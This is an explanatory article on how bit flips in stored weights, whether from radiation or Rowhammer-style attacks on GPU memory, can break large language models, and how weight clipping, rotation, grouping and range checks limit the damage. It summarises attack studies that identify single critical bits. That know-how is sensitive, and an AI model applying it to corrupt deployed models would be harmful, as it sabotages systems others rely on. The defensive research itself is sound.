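# Outlier smoothing as a defence against bit flips in large language models

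## What are bit flips, outliers and smoothing?

A large language model predicts text one fragment (a token) at a time by multiplying and adding numbers. Billions of these numbers, called weights, are set during training and stay unchanged in memory while the model runs. Each weight is stored as a short row of bits, and a bit flip changes one of those bits from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Most single flips have almost no effect, because one weight among billions usually matters little, but a few are so damaging that just one can make a fluent model produce nonsense.

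Outlier smoothing is a defence against the most harmful bit flips. It assumes that some of the numbers inside a model are far larger than the rest, and that a flip does most harm when it involves one of them. The term covers two operations. Weight clipping forces every weight into a fixed range. Rotation mixes a layer's inputs so that no single input dominates, and mixes the weights to match, which leaves the layer's output unchanged in exact arithmetic. The best-documented defence for language models, RoR, is a rotation designed specifically against bit flips (Liu and Chen, 2026, *Rotated Robustness*).

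### The linear layer

Most of the arithmetic in a language model happens in linear layers. A linear layer takes a table of numbers X, with one row per token and one column per feature, and multiplies it by a matrix of weights W:

Y = XW

The entries of X, called activations, change with every text, while W stays fixed. For one token and one output, the multiplication is a weighted sum, y = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + x_d w_d, where d is the number of features. Column j of X, called channel j, is therefore multiplied only by row j of W, so an error in that row is multiplied by the value in channel j when it reaches the output. The output then passes to the next layer with the error included.

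Researchers mostly use perplexity to measure how badly a fault has damaged a model. They run the model over a test text and record the probability p it gave to each token that came next. Perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p), where N is the number of tokens and the sum covers all of them. Lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20, as if it were guessing among twenty equally likely candidates each time. Liu and Chen count any trial that ends with a perplexity above 100 as a catastrophic failure. Perplexity does not reflect every kind of damage, though. Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, chose flips that make a model's answers far too long but leave its perplexity and benchmark scores largely unchanged.

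### How memory stores a weight

INT8 storage holds each weight as an eight-bit whole number q between −128 and 127. The model recovers the weight by multiplying q by a quantisation scale s that many weights share. In the models Liu and Chen tested, all the weights that feed one output share a scale. To store a weight w, the software divides it by s, rounds the result and replaces anything outside the range with the nearest limit.

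The eight bits use two's complement, in which the top bit counts for −128 and the others for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. With a scale of 0.01, a weight of 0.20 is stored as the integer 20, or 00010100 in bits. Flipping the lowest bit changes the integer to 21 and the weight to 0.21, which hardly matters. Flipping the top bit changes the integer to 20 − 128 = −108 and the weight to −1.08. A single flip in this format can change a weight by at most 128 times the scale, so a larger scale allows larger errors.

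BF16 stores each weight in sixteen bits, with no shared scale. One bit holds the sign, eight hold an exponent and seven hold a fraction. For ordinary values, the weight equals ± 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction/128). The weight 0.25 has an exponent field of 125 and a fraction of zero. Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes the weight to about 0.252, while flipping the top exponent bit changes the exponent field to 253 and the weight to 2¹²⁶, a number with 38 digits.

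Lin and colleagues describe the same unevenness in the older 32-bit format, which has the same sign and exponent bits but a longer fraction. They say that flipping the top exponent bit of 1.5 gives roughly 3.1 × 10³⁸, but that flip fills the exponent field with ones, a pattern the format reserves for infinity and "not a number". The mistake matters little for a language model, since either value ruins any calculation that uses it. A bit flip in INT8 cannot cause such a huge jump, so a defence that works for one format may not work for the other.

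### Where bit flips come from

Some bit flips are accidental. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) notes that cosmic radiation and electromagnetic interference can disturb a memory cell. Trying to save power by running a chip at too low a voltage can do the same. Attackers can also cause flips deliberately. The best-known method is Rowhammer, in which a program's accesses to some rows of a memory chip disturb the charge in neighbouring rows that it has no permission to write to. The attacker only needs to be able to run code on the same machine.

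For years the evidence for Rowhammer came from the main memory of ordinary processors, but language models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) showed that this memory is vulnerable too, producing eight flips on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6, a common type of graphics memory. A single flip was enough to lower the accuracy of image classifiers by 56 to 80 per cent, because it landed in the top exponent bit of a weight. They tested five image models and no language models, with the card's error-correcting code (ECC) switched off.

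ECC stores extra check bits alongside the data. The version on these cards corrects any single flipped bit within a small block, probably of 16 bytes, and detects two flipped bits but cannot repair them. Three or more flips in a block can go undetected, and the hardware may then "correct" the block to a wrong value. ECC is ample protection against eight scattered flips, and NVIDIA recommended that users turn it on.

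The margin is now much smaller. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) caused between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards of the same generation (A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000) with ECC off. They counted 387 pairs of flips that ECC could have detected but not repaired, and two triples that it could have missed. Their per-bank averages imply a total of roughly 190,000 flips, of which ECC would have repaired more than 99 per cent. But with ECC on, the A6000 still had an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each one forced a reset. The card took around ten milliseconds to shut down after detecting such an error, and programs could still read the corrupted data during that time.

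The team used these errors to crash the card and take control of the host computer, but did not alter a language model's weights. Their work therefore leaves open how easily an attacker could cause a particular flip in a particular weight with ECC running. But an attacker who controls the host can overwrite the whole model, and smoothing would not help against that.

The same test produced no flips on NVIDIA's A10, its newer Ada-generation cards or the A30, the only card tested with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the type that large data-centre GPUs use. HBM is still vulnerable in principle. *ColumnDisturb* (2025) reports disturbance flips in all four HBM2 chips tested, but only after the cells had gone one to four seconds without a refresh. GPU memory normally refreshes every row within tens of milliseconds, so this result does not demonstrate an attack on a working GPU.

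Accidental flips look like a smaller problem where ECC is running. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analyses two and a half years of error logs from a research cluster with 1,168 NVIDIA GPUs. The logs left out single-bit errors, because ECC fixes them automatically, and double-bit errors were rare. The average time between errors was over thirty times longer for the memory than for the rest of the GPU hardware.

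So the case for protecting the weights is strongest where ECC is absent or off, and some cards do run without it. ECC takes up 6.25 per cent of the memory on these workstation cards and can slow them by up to 10 per cent, and the cloud provider that rented the *GPUThor* team three of its four cards gave customers no way to enable it. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing for research, passed on NVIDIA's guidance in August with the advice not to treat ECC as a complete mitigation by itself.

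### Three kinds of tester

Tests of a defence differ mainly in how much knowledge goes into choosing which bits to flip. Random-fault tests use none, and give every stored bit the same small probability of flipping, called the bit error rate. Liu and Chen use a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in one experiment, which means about 2,400 flips per trial for a layer of a million INT8 weights (eight million bits). Properly functioning memory has a far lower error rate, but a high rate lets rare failures show up within a few hundred trials.

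An attacker who sees the deployed weights is more dangerous. This attacker knows the model's architecture, can read the integers stored in memory and can compute gradients, which estimate how much the model's error would change if a given weight changed slightly. The attacker does not know how the defence is configured. If the defender has rotated the model, the attacker works on the rotated weights as they are.

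The usual test attack at this level is progressive bit search. It uses gradients to pick the bit whose flip should do the most damage, flips it, and then repeats the search on the damaged model.

An adaptive attacker also knows the defence, including its settings, and runs a new search on the protected model. This is the hardest test and should count most in security, since an attacker will eventually learn how a published defence works. Liu and Chen's version is fairly narrow because their attacker tries to recreate a specific one-bit failure that existed before the rotation. Even if that proves difficult, the rotated model could still have weak bits of its own. In all of their tests, only the INT8 bits of linear-layer weights can flip.

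### Outlier weights and outlier activation channels

The term "outlier" can refer to a weight or an activation channel. An outlier weight is a stored weight far larger in magnitude than the others in its row, group or layer. An outlier activation channel is a column of a layer's input X whose values are far larger than those in the other columns. A layer can have one without the other.

A layer with four inputs and one output can show how an outlier increases the harm from a bit flip. Its activations are 0.2, −0.1, 6 and 0.1, and its weights are 0.30, −0.20, 0.10 and 0.25. The third activation is an outlier, and its weight is the smallest of the four in magnitude. The output is 0.06 + 0.02 + 0.60 + 0.025 = 0.705. If the largest weight is stored as 127, the scale is 0.30/127, and flipping the top bit of any weight changes it by about 0.3. That flip shifts the output by 0.06 if it occurs in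 the first weight, but by 1.8, more than twice the correct output, if it occurs in the third.

If the last weight is an outlier of 5 instead of 0.25, the scale must grow to 5/127 to represent it. All four weights share the scale, so flipping the top bit of any one of them now changes that weight by about 5.

| Error in the output after one top-bit flip | Largest weight 0.30 | Largest weight 5 |
|---|---|---|
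| Flip in the first weight (activation 0.2) | 0.06 | 1.0 |
| Flip in the third weight (activation 6) | 1.8 | 30 |

An outlier weight makes bit flips in neighbouring weights more harmful, and neither of the weights that flipped in the table is itself large. An outlier channel amplifies any error it multiplies.

The activations of 6 and 0.2 are close to real values in OPT-125M, a small open language model. Liu and Chen traced several ruinous single-bit faults in that model to weights that multiply the activations of one channel, number 706. Its activations reach about 6, while those of the surrounding channels mostly stay within 0.2 of zero. Other models have far more extreme channels. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) calls activations "massive" only if they are above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. Channel 706 would not meet that definition, but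 the paper finds massive activations in LLaMA, GPT-2 and Qwen models.

*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that these outliers appear mostly at the first token of a text and at tokens that carry little meaning, such as full stops. They also fall in the same few channels whatever the text, so a bit that is dangerous for one prompt is likely to be dangerous for many others. This consistency also makes a defence practical, because an engineer can find the channels once, on sample text, and prepare the model before deployment.

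Clipping the weight of 5 to 0.30 brings the scale back down and returns the layer to the left-hand column of the table, but it also changes what the layer computes. It leaves the activation of 6 unchanged, so a flip in the third weight still changes the output thirty times as much as one in the first. Rotation spreads that 6 over many channels, so the multiplier at any one weight falls. But it also rewrites every weight it mixes, and the new weights need a new scale, which may be smaller or larger than the old one.

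## Why does the largest weight set the damage one flip can do?

Clipping and rotation look like very different operations, but both act on the same short formula. Suppose a flip changes the weight w_j by Δw and leaves the other weights and all the activations alone. Only one product in the layer's weighted sum changes, so the new output minus the old one is

Δy = x_j(w_j + Δw) − x_j w_j = x_j Δw

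The damage from a flip is the change in the weight, Δw, multiplied by the activation, x_j, so a defence can shrink either one. Clipping reduces Δw, while rotation mainly reduces the largest x_j. If flips hit several weights that feed the same output, their errors are summed and may partly cancel.

The model uses the faulty weight for every token, so the error varies with the activation. Liu and Chen use the largest error over a whole text, which is |Δw| times the largest magnitude channel j reaches in that text. How large Δw can get depends on the storage format.

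### INT8 weights

Number the eight bits from 0 (the lowest) to 7 (the top). Flipping bit b moves the stored integer by 2^b, so it changes the weight by 2^b × s, where s is the quantisation scale. The software usually picks s so that the largest weight sharing it becomes 127. If that weight has magnitude M, then s = M/127, and flipping the top bit changes a weight by

128 × s = (128/127) × M

which is slightly more than M. Bit 6 does half as much damage, bit 5 a quarter, and so on down to M/127 for bit 0.

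The weight's own value does not appear in this result. A top-bit flip moves a tiny weight just as far as it moves the largest one, which is why, as *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) notes, it can turn a very small positive number into a very large negative one. Take a weight of 0.02 that shares its scale with a weight of 1.0, and compare it with the same weight after clipping has cut the range to 0.2:

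| | Largest weight 1.0 | Range clipped to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0.00787 | 0.00157 |
| Stored integer for 0.02 | 3 | 13 |
| Integer after the top bit flips | −125 | −115 |
| Weight after the flip | −0.98 | −0.18 |

With an activation of 6, the flip shifts the output by about 6 in the first case and by 1.2 in the second. The smaller scale also stores the weight more accurately, as 0.0205 instead of 0.0236.

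The damage from a flip depends on how large the largest weight is relative to the ordinary ones, not on how small the weights are overall. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) tested weight clipping on image classifiers in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* and pointed out that shrinking all the weights together achieves nothing. The correct output shrinks as much as the error does, and rescaling a network's weights usually leaves its decision unchanged. Dividing every weight in the example by five would turn 0.02 into 0.004, and a top-bit flip would still change it by about 50 times its own size. Clipping lowers only the outlier and leaves the 0.02 as it is, so the flip changes that weight by 10 times its size.

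A random flip usually does less than the worst one. *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks* (2022) puts the typical change in an INT8 value, as a root mean square over the eight bits, at about M/√6, or 0.41M. Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, derive the expected squared error in a layer's output at a bit error rate of p. For 8-bit weights with s = M/127 and a low p, their formula comes to about

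E[(Δy)²] ≈ 1.35 × p × M² × (x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²)

Rotation by an orthogonal matrix doesn't change the sum of the squared activations, so it can reduce the average squared error from random flips only by lowering M. If M stays the same, rotation only changes how the error is distributed. In the earlier four-input layer, with activations of 0.2, −0.1, 6 and 0.1, a perfectly even rotation would produce four activations of about 3. With the same M, the worst flip would do half as much damage, but it could occur in any of the four weights.

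Replacing a few huge errors with many moderate ones helps if a model tolerates the moderate ones better. *ReaLM* (2025) gives some support for this. It reports that one large error and several smaller ones can cause the same overall deviation in a layer's results but affect a language model very differently. The sensitive parts of the model failed after only a few large errors.

### Sharing the scale among fewer weights

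An outlier raises the scale only for the weights that share that scale, so a designer can also limit the damage by using each scale for fewer weights. *Variable Bit-width Quantization* (2026), for example, splits each weight matrix into groups of 64 and sets each group's scale from its own largest weight.

Suppose 4,096 weights feed one output, one of them is 1.0 and the rest lie within 0.2 of zero. If they all share a single scale, a top-bit flip in any of them changes that weight by about 1. If each group of 64 has its own scale, a flip can cause that large a change only in the outlier and the 63 weights grouped with it. A top-bit flip in any of the other 4,032 changes the weight by about 0.2 at most. The chance that a random top-bit flip causes the larger error falls from certainty to 1 in 64, but an attacker who can choose the bit will still find one of those 64 weights. Clipping the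 outlier reduces the largest possible error, which using small groups does not.

Stutz and colleagues measured the effect of sharing a scale at a much coarser level. They trained one 8-bit image classifier with a single scale for the whole network and another with a separate scale for each layer. Without flips, the two misclassified 4.6 and 4.4 per cent of test images respectively. At a bit error rate of 0.05 per cent, the single-scale network misclassified 86.0 per cent, close to the 90 per cent expected from guessing, while the network with per-layer scales misclassified 5.5 per cent.

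The same experiments show that the damage depends on rounding as well as scale. In a 4-bit classifier with clipped weights, rounding to the nearest integer instead of always rounding down cut the error rate under flips from 90.4 to 5.8 per cent. The choice of rounding hardly affected accuracy when no bits flipped. The formula for Δw cannot explain the difference, because rounding does not change how far a flip moves a weight.

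Smaller groups need more storage. *M-ANT* (2025) uses one 16-bit scale for every 128 weights, which raises 4-bit storage to 4.125 bits per weight. Designers accept this because grouping helps preserve accuracy. In the same paper, using one scale per channel worsened a LLaMA model's perplexity from 5.68 to 6.85, and grouping reduced that loss. A model that already uses small groups therefore gets some unplanned protection from faults, although a fault can also corrupt the extra scales.

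### BF16 weights

This reasoning does not apply to BF16, where the effect of a flip does not depend on the largest weight. Flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by a power of two, and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the weight by that power. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) lists these factors by bit position. The last column below applies them to a weight of 0.05, whose exponent field is 122 (01111010 in binary).

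| Bit flipped | If it was 0 | If it was 1 | 0.05 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | × −1 | × −1 | −0.05 |
| Exponent, top bit | × 2¹²⁸ | ÷ 2¹²⁸ | 1.7 × 10³⁷ |
| Exponent, second | × 2⁶⁴ | ÷ 2⁶⁴ | 2.7 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Exponent, third | × 2³² | ÷ 2³² | 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Exponent, fourth | × 2¹⁶ | ÷ 2¹⁶ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Exponent, fifth | × 2⁸ | ÷ 2⁸ | 0.0002 |
| Exponent, sixth | × 2⁴ | ÷ 2⁴ | 0.80 |
| Exponent, seventh | × 2² | ÷ 2² | 0.0125 |
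| Exponent, lowest | × 2 | ÷ 2 | 0.10 |
| Fraction, top bit | up to × 1.5 | down to × 0.67 | 0.034 |
| Fraction, lowest | up to × 1.008 | down to × 0.992 | 0.0498 |

Only one of these flips is disastrous, and almost every weight is vulnerable to it. A number below 2 in magnitude has an exponent field of 127 or less, so its top exponent bit is 0. Flipping that bit multiplies the number by 2¹²⁸, except that an exact zero becomes 2. If the weight's magnitude is at least 1 but below 2, the flip changes its exponent field from 127 to 255, which encodes infinity or "not a number" (NaN).

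Smoothing barely reduces the damage from a flip in the top exponent bit of a floating-point weight. Clipping a weight of 1.0 to 0.2 changes the result of the flip from infinity to 6.8 × 10³⁷. Rotation does no better, because even if it made the activation multiplied by that weight a thousand times smaller, the error would still be far too large for the rest of the model to compensate for.

Keeping the weights below 2 does leave each with only one dangerous exponent bit, the top one. If that bit stays at 0, flipping any other bit leaves the exponent field at 127 or less and the weight still below 2. Above 2, the top bit is 1, so flipping it shrinks the weight almost to zero. But most of the bits below it are 0, and flipping the second one multiplies the weight by 2⁶⁴. *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling* (2024) makes the same distinction for the 32-bit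 and 16-bit formats, where a weight below 2 has one dangerous exponent bit and a larger weight has several. Even with a cap of 2, a model has billions of dangerous bits, one per weight.

Making the numbers even smaller can backfire. *TrainSDC* (2026) studies flips in gradients, which are often tiny during training. Tiny numbers have more zeros in their exponent fields, so a flip is more likely to enlarge them. The paper proposes multiplying all the gradients by a power of two, which moves them to exponent codes where a flip is more likely to shrink them. A defence for INT8 would instead try to lower the largest values.

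Fault tests by Ko and colleagues fit the arithmetic. They injected flips into a BF16 version of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open language model, one bit position at a time. Flips in the sign and fraction bits had little effect on accuracy until the bit error rate reached 10⁻⁵, but exponent flips caused failures at 10⁻¹². With an average of about 1.5 flips per trial in the top exponent bit, accuracy fell nearly to chance in 10 of 100 trials. The flips could land in weights or activations, and activations outnumbered weights by about 156 to 1, so these figures mostly describe faults in activations.

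*From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study with the same limitation. It tested 16 models that handle text, images or speech, mostly by corrupting intermediate results. Each test flipped one chosen bit in every number of a table. In BF16, flipping any one of the four lowest fraction bits reduced quality by less than 1 per cent, but flipping an exponent bit made the models collapse.

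Floating-point weights therefore need a range check at run time. The software compares each weight with known limits as it reads it, and replaces any weight outside them. Clipping the stored weights beforehand makes this check more effective but cannot replace it, because the flip happens after the clipping. If every uncorrupted weight lies within ±0.2 and the check replaces anything outside that range with zero, a flip can change a weight by at most 0.4, which happens when a weight of 0.2 changes sign. The largest weight then limits the damage, as it does in INT8. The check must also catch NaN, because any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so a test for "greater than 0.2" lets it through.

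### FP8 and 4-bit formats

The newer, smaller formats fall between these two cases. FP8 stores a floating-point number in eight bits, four or five of which hold the exponent. Flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 256 if there are four exponent bits and by 65,536 if there are five. Software often scales the weights so that the largest one sits at the top of the format's range. No finite stored value can then exceed M, so a flip that leaves the weight finite changes it by at most 2M. Smoothing therefore helps again, except against flips that produce infinity or NaN.

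For 4-bit integers the scale is M/7, and flipping the top bit changes a weight by 8M/7. Using fewer bits therefore does not reduce the worst error relative to the largest weight, but the small groups that usually come with 4-bit formats do help.

Block floating point gives each block of numbers one shared exponent, normally the largest in the block, and stores only a sign and a fraction for each number. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *From Characterization to Microarchitecture*, injected faults into a simulated chip that uses this format. In the parts that store numbers, fraction errors rarely made a model fail, because the size of each error was limited. Exponent errors caused most of the damage. A single flip in a shared exponent rescales every number in the block, and smoothing the weights does not prevent that.

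*SilentStriker* (2025) directly compares two formats. Its targeted attack needed about 20 flips to sharply reduce the maths accuracy of an INT8 version of LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, and about 40 for a version in FP4, a 4-bit floating-point format. The comparison covers only one model and one attack, so it is weak evidence about 4-bit formats in general.

### From one layer to the final output

The relation Δy = x_j Δw is exact, but only for the layer where the flip occurs. Liu and Chen describe it as local and do not treat it as a limit on the error in the model's final output. Later layers can shrink or enlarge the error.

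Bacellar and colleagues use a simple model in which every layer multiplies an incoming error by the same factor, λ. After 30 layers, an error would shrink to about 4 per cent of its original size if λ were 0.9, and grow about 17-fold if λ were 1.1. Whether a flip mattered would therefore depend on a small difference in λ, which nobody can determine by inspecting the weights. Real layers do not all share one factor, and the team ran its experiments on small networks rather than language models.

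Some parts of a language model can tolerate very large errors. In tests on T5, an older language model, *Concurrent Linguistic Error Detection (CLED)* (2024) found that flips in the high exponent bits of the query and key weights had a negligible effect. These weights produce the scores that determine how much attention each token pays to the others. A function called softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, so the most a very high score can do is direct all the attention to one token. Similar flips in the value weights, which carry the content passed between tokens, did serious harm.

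A flip's position in the network also matters, but the evidence about its effect conflicts. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, injected faults into three open language models across thirteen tasks. They found that layers with more outputs than inputs tend to dampen an error, that layers with fewer outputs than inputs tend to amplify it, and that the network's early blocks can correct some errors on their own. *ReaLM*, however, reports that earlier layers are more vulnerable, at least to errors that occur while the model processes its prompt. A defender who ranked a model's bits by the local formula alone would therefore rank some of them badly wrong.

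## Which single bits break a model in practice?

If the formula Δy = x_j Δw is a good guide, the most destructive flip in an INT8 model should hit the top bit of a weight that multiplies an outlier activation channel. Liu and Chen found several flips of this kind by flipping bits at random, waiting for the model to fail and working backwards to the cause.

### From a failed trial to one bit

The search ran 500 random-fault trials on an INT8 version of OPT-125M, at a bit error rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴. The model's linear layers hold about 85 million weights, so each trial flipped roughly 200,000 bits. Perplexity usually stayed near its normal value of 25, but it passed 100 in 26 trials (5.2 per cent) and reached 6,442 in the worst one.

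The number of flips was almost the same in every trial, so it can't explain why a few failed. For some of the failed trials, Liu and Chen repeatedly narrowed down the set of flipped bits, then replayed the remaining flips one at a time. Some of these flips ruined the model on their own, so each of those bits is a single point of failure. The ones they traced in OPT-125M were all in weights that multiply channel 706 of an early layer, the outlier channel with activations of about 6.

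Liu and Chen then examined one verified single point of failure in each of three models. All three are top bits.

| Model | Where the weight is | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Peak activation of its channel | Rank of that channel in its layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | Feed-forward part, early block | 25.17 | 2,480 | 7.81 | 2nd of 768 |
| Llama-2-7B | Attention values, early block | 5.18 | 21,800 | 9.44 | 1st of 4,096 |
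| Qwen2.5-7B | Feed-forward part, early block | 6.13 | 428,000 | 141 | 1st of 3,584 |

The peak is the largest magnitude the channel reached over 128 sample passages. A language model is a stack of many similar units called blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The Llama-2 fault is in the value weights, the part of attention where faults also caused serious harm in the earlier tests on T5.

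These cases show that the mechanism exists, but they are weak evidence of how common it is, because Liu and Chen selected them for having caused a collapse. A fairer test would also count the flips that hit an outlier channel and did nothing. The OPT-125M trials allow a rough estimate. Channel 706 multiplies 3,072 weights in that layer, so at this bit error rate about 60 per cent of trials should flip the top bit of at least one of them. Only 5 per cent of trials failed, so the model must survive most top-bit flips even in the most suspicious channel.

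One likely reason is that each output has its own quantisation scale, so the same flip changes some weights much more than others. Another is that OPT models pass this layer's outputs through a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so an error that pushes an output far below zero only sets it to zero.

Liu and Chen ran the same kind of test on four more unprotected models:

| Model | Flips per trial | Trials with perplexity above 100 | Worst perplexity |
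|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.2 million | 26 of 500 | 6,442 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.9 million | 2 of 1,000 | 226 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 1 of 1,000 | 153 |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 1 of 1,000 | 934 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 34 of 1,000 | 32,500 |

These rates give a rough idea of how many bits can break a model on their own. If each failure came from a single decisive bit, a model with n such bits would fail in about n × 3 × 10⁻⁴ of trials. That implies about 170 decisive bits among the 680 million in OPT-125M, and about 110 among the 52 billion in Qwen2.5-7B. The true numbers may be lower, since some failures may have needed several flips together. The other three models each failed only once or twice in a thousand trials, which is too few for an estimate.

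Random trials can also miss the rare bits that cause severe damage, because any particular bit has only a 26 per cent chance of flipping at least once in a thousand trials at this rate. Flipping the bit behind the verified fault in Llama-2-7B raises perplexity to 21,800, but the worst random trial on that model reached only 934, so the trials probably never flipped that bit.

The size of the outlier channel doesn't reliably predict a model's failure rate either. Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B received almost the same number of flips, and the one with the far larger peak activation failed 34 times as often. But of the three models in the first table, OPT-125M has the smallest peak and the highest failure rate.

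### Testing chosen bits one at a time

Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, started with bits that published attack methods flag as dangerous. In each of three models, they took 64 bits from each of five selection methods and flipped them one at a time, restoring the original weights before each test. They used INT8 with one scale per weight matrix.

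The table gives the number of bits, out of 64, that pushed perplexity above 100. Unflipped, the models had perplexities between 8 and 14.

| Selection method | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNL (no real text) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1-DNL (no real text) | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| GDF (sample text) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| AttentionBreaker (sample text) | 64 | 0 | 62 |
| Progressive bit search (sample text) | 2 | 4 | 37 |

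About four in five of these bits left perplexity below 100, even though an attack method had selected them. The counts depend heavily on both the method and the model, so they can't be used to estimate the share of all bits in a model that are dangerous. Testing bits one at a time also puts progressive bit search at a disadvantage, because it builds up damage over many flips, and a bit late in its list may do little alone.

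The GDF result bears most directly on outliers. *Invisible Hands* (2025), which introduced GDF, scores each weight by its magnitude times the norm (overall size) of the activations it is applied to. This resembles an idea from pruning, which deletes weights to make a model smaller. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2024) found that magnitude times activation was a much better guide than magnitude alone to which weights a model can lose.

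But GDF's score was designed for pruning, so it estimates how much removing a weight would affect the output. The damage from flipping the top bit of an INT8 weight does not depend on the weight's size, so GDF can rank a large weight above a small one even when flipping either one's top bit would do the same damage. Only 3 of the 192 bits it selected were damaging. This is also some evidence against the idea that large activations alone explain the damage, since a high score usually requires a large activation. The test is limited, though, because all the bits GDF selected for each model came from a single block.

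Gemma-2-2B resisted four of the five methods completely. Wang and colleagues suggest that differences in activation outliers may partly explain this, but they did not test this hypothesis.

In the same experiments, whether a model counted as broken often depended on whether perplexity or accuracy was measured. Flipping AttentionBreaker's bits raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity above 1,000 in 61 of 64 cases, but only one of the 64 flips cut its accuracy by half or more on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark with four possible answers per question. The undamaged model scored 47.1 per cent, so even blind guessing, which scores about 25 per cent, would cut its accuracy by only 47 per cent. With 60 of the 64 flips, the model's top-ranked token was not one of the four answer letters on at least 90 per cent of questions, so the accuracy threshold missed nearly all of the broken models.

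Some milder faults changed the model's behaviour but reduced its accuracy only slightly. At least 14 of the bit flips found by progressive bit search each made Llama-2-7B give the same answer to more than half of the questions, while its accuracy fell by less than a tenth.

Bits that break a model can still break it after further training. Wang and colleagues flipped the same 64 AttentionBreaker bits in three models that combine Llama-2-7B with an image reader. Every flip cut accuracy by at least half, even though the developers had adapted the language model to work with images. *SBFA* (2025), another attack that needs only one flip, also reports damage that carries over between tasks. It finds critical bits in many layers and types of weight.

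### Layers, bit positions and formats

A single random flip usually does much less damage. Huang and colleagues flipped one random bit per trial in three models that stored numbers in float16, a 16-bit format with five exponent bits. Averaged over the models, a flip in a weight lowered the score on any multiple-choice task by at most 1.9 percentage points. On tasks that required a written solution, the largest drop was 5.0 points, in a coding test. These averages can hide a few complete failures, because one random flip in sixteen hits the top exponent bit.

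To compare bit positions, the team corrupted activations instead of weights. Phi-3.5-mini answered 62.8 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly with flips in the top exponent bit, and at least 80.5 per cent with flips in any other position. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2025) also single out the exponent in *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs*, and their defence gives exponent bits special protection.

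Huang and colleagues rank quantised integers as the most resilient format, followed by float16, float32 and BF16. A plausible explanation is that flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a float16 number by 65,536, but a float32 or BF16 number by 2¹²⁸. A random flip is also half as likely to hit that bit in float32 as in BF16, because float32 has twice as many bits.

Huang and colleagues found the last three or four blocks most sensitive, whereas all three of Liu and Chen's verified single points of failure are near the start. These results seem contradictory, but the two teams tested different faults. Huang and colleagues corrupted an activation while the model was producing the first token of its answer, and an error in the last few blocks has few later layers to correct it. Liu and Chen tested faulty weights, and a faulty weight in an early block affects every token and passes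 its errors to all the later blocks. Neither finding should be applied to the other kind of fault.

In the activation tests, the most sensitive part of a block was the down-projection, the last matrix in the feed-forward network, which compresses a wide set of features back to the model's normal width. Flips there lowered scores on the yes-or-no questions by 7 to 10 percentage points.

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, instead identify the attention and output layers as the most sensitive in models saved as .gguf files, a common format for running compressed models. Their results only partly support this. Flips in those layers raised perplexity most, but average accuracy was lowest after flips in the feed-forward layers, at 0.18 compared with 0.24 for the output layer and 0.29 for attention. The paper also does not make clear how many bits each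 trial flipped. It is easier to accept the broader findings that 15 deliberately chosen bits did far more harm than 15 random ones and that smaller models were more fragile.

### Super weights

In all these cases the fault adds an error to the output. A model can also fail because it loses a weight it depends on. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that zeroing one particular weight, which they call a super weight, destroyed Llama-7B's ability to generate text.

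| Llama-7B | Perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.67 | 70.1% |
| One super weight set to zero | 1,211 | 35.1% |
| 7,000 other largest weights set to zero | 6.08 | 69.2% |

The super weight is large, but some of those 7,000 weights are larger. It stands out because it sits in a down-projection in an early block, where it multiplies an already unusually large activation. The product is an enormous activation, which passes through the rest of the model almost unchanged because each block adds its result to its input instead of replacing it.

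One effect of the super weight is to make common filler words less probable. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4 per cent. Without the super weight, the most probable next word was "the", at 9.0 per cent. Restoring the enormous activation by hand recovered only about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy, so the super weight must affect the model in other ways too.

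Yu and colleagues found super weights in every model they list, usually one to three and at most six. They say these weights are always in an early layer, but their list includes one in block 24 of OLMo-7B's 32 blocks. Instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests, did not change the weights' locations in the models they checked.

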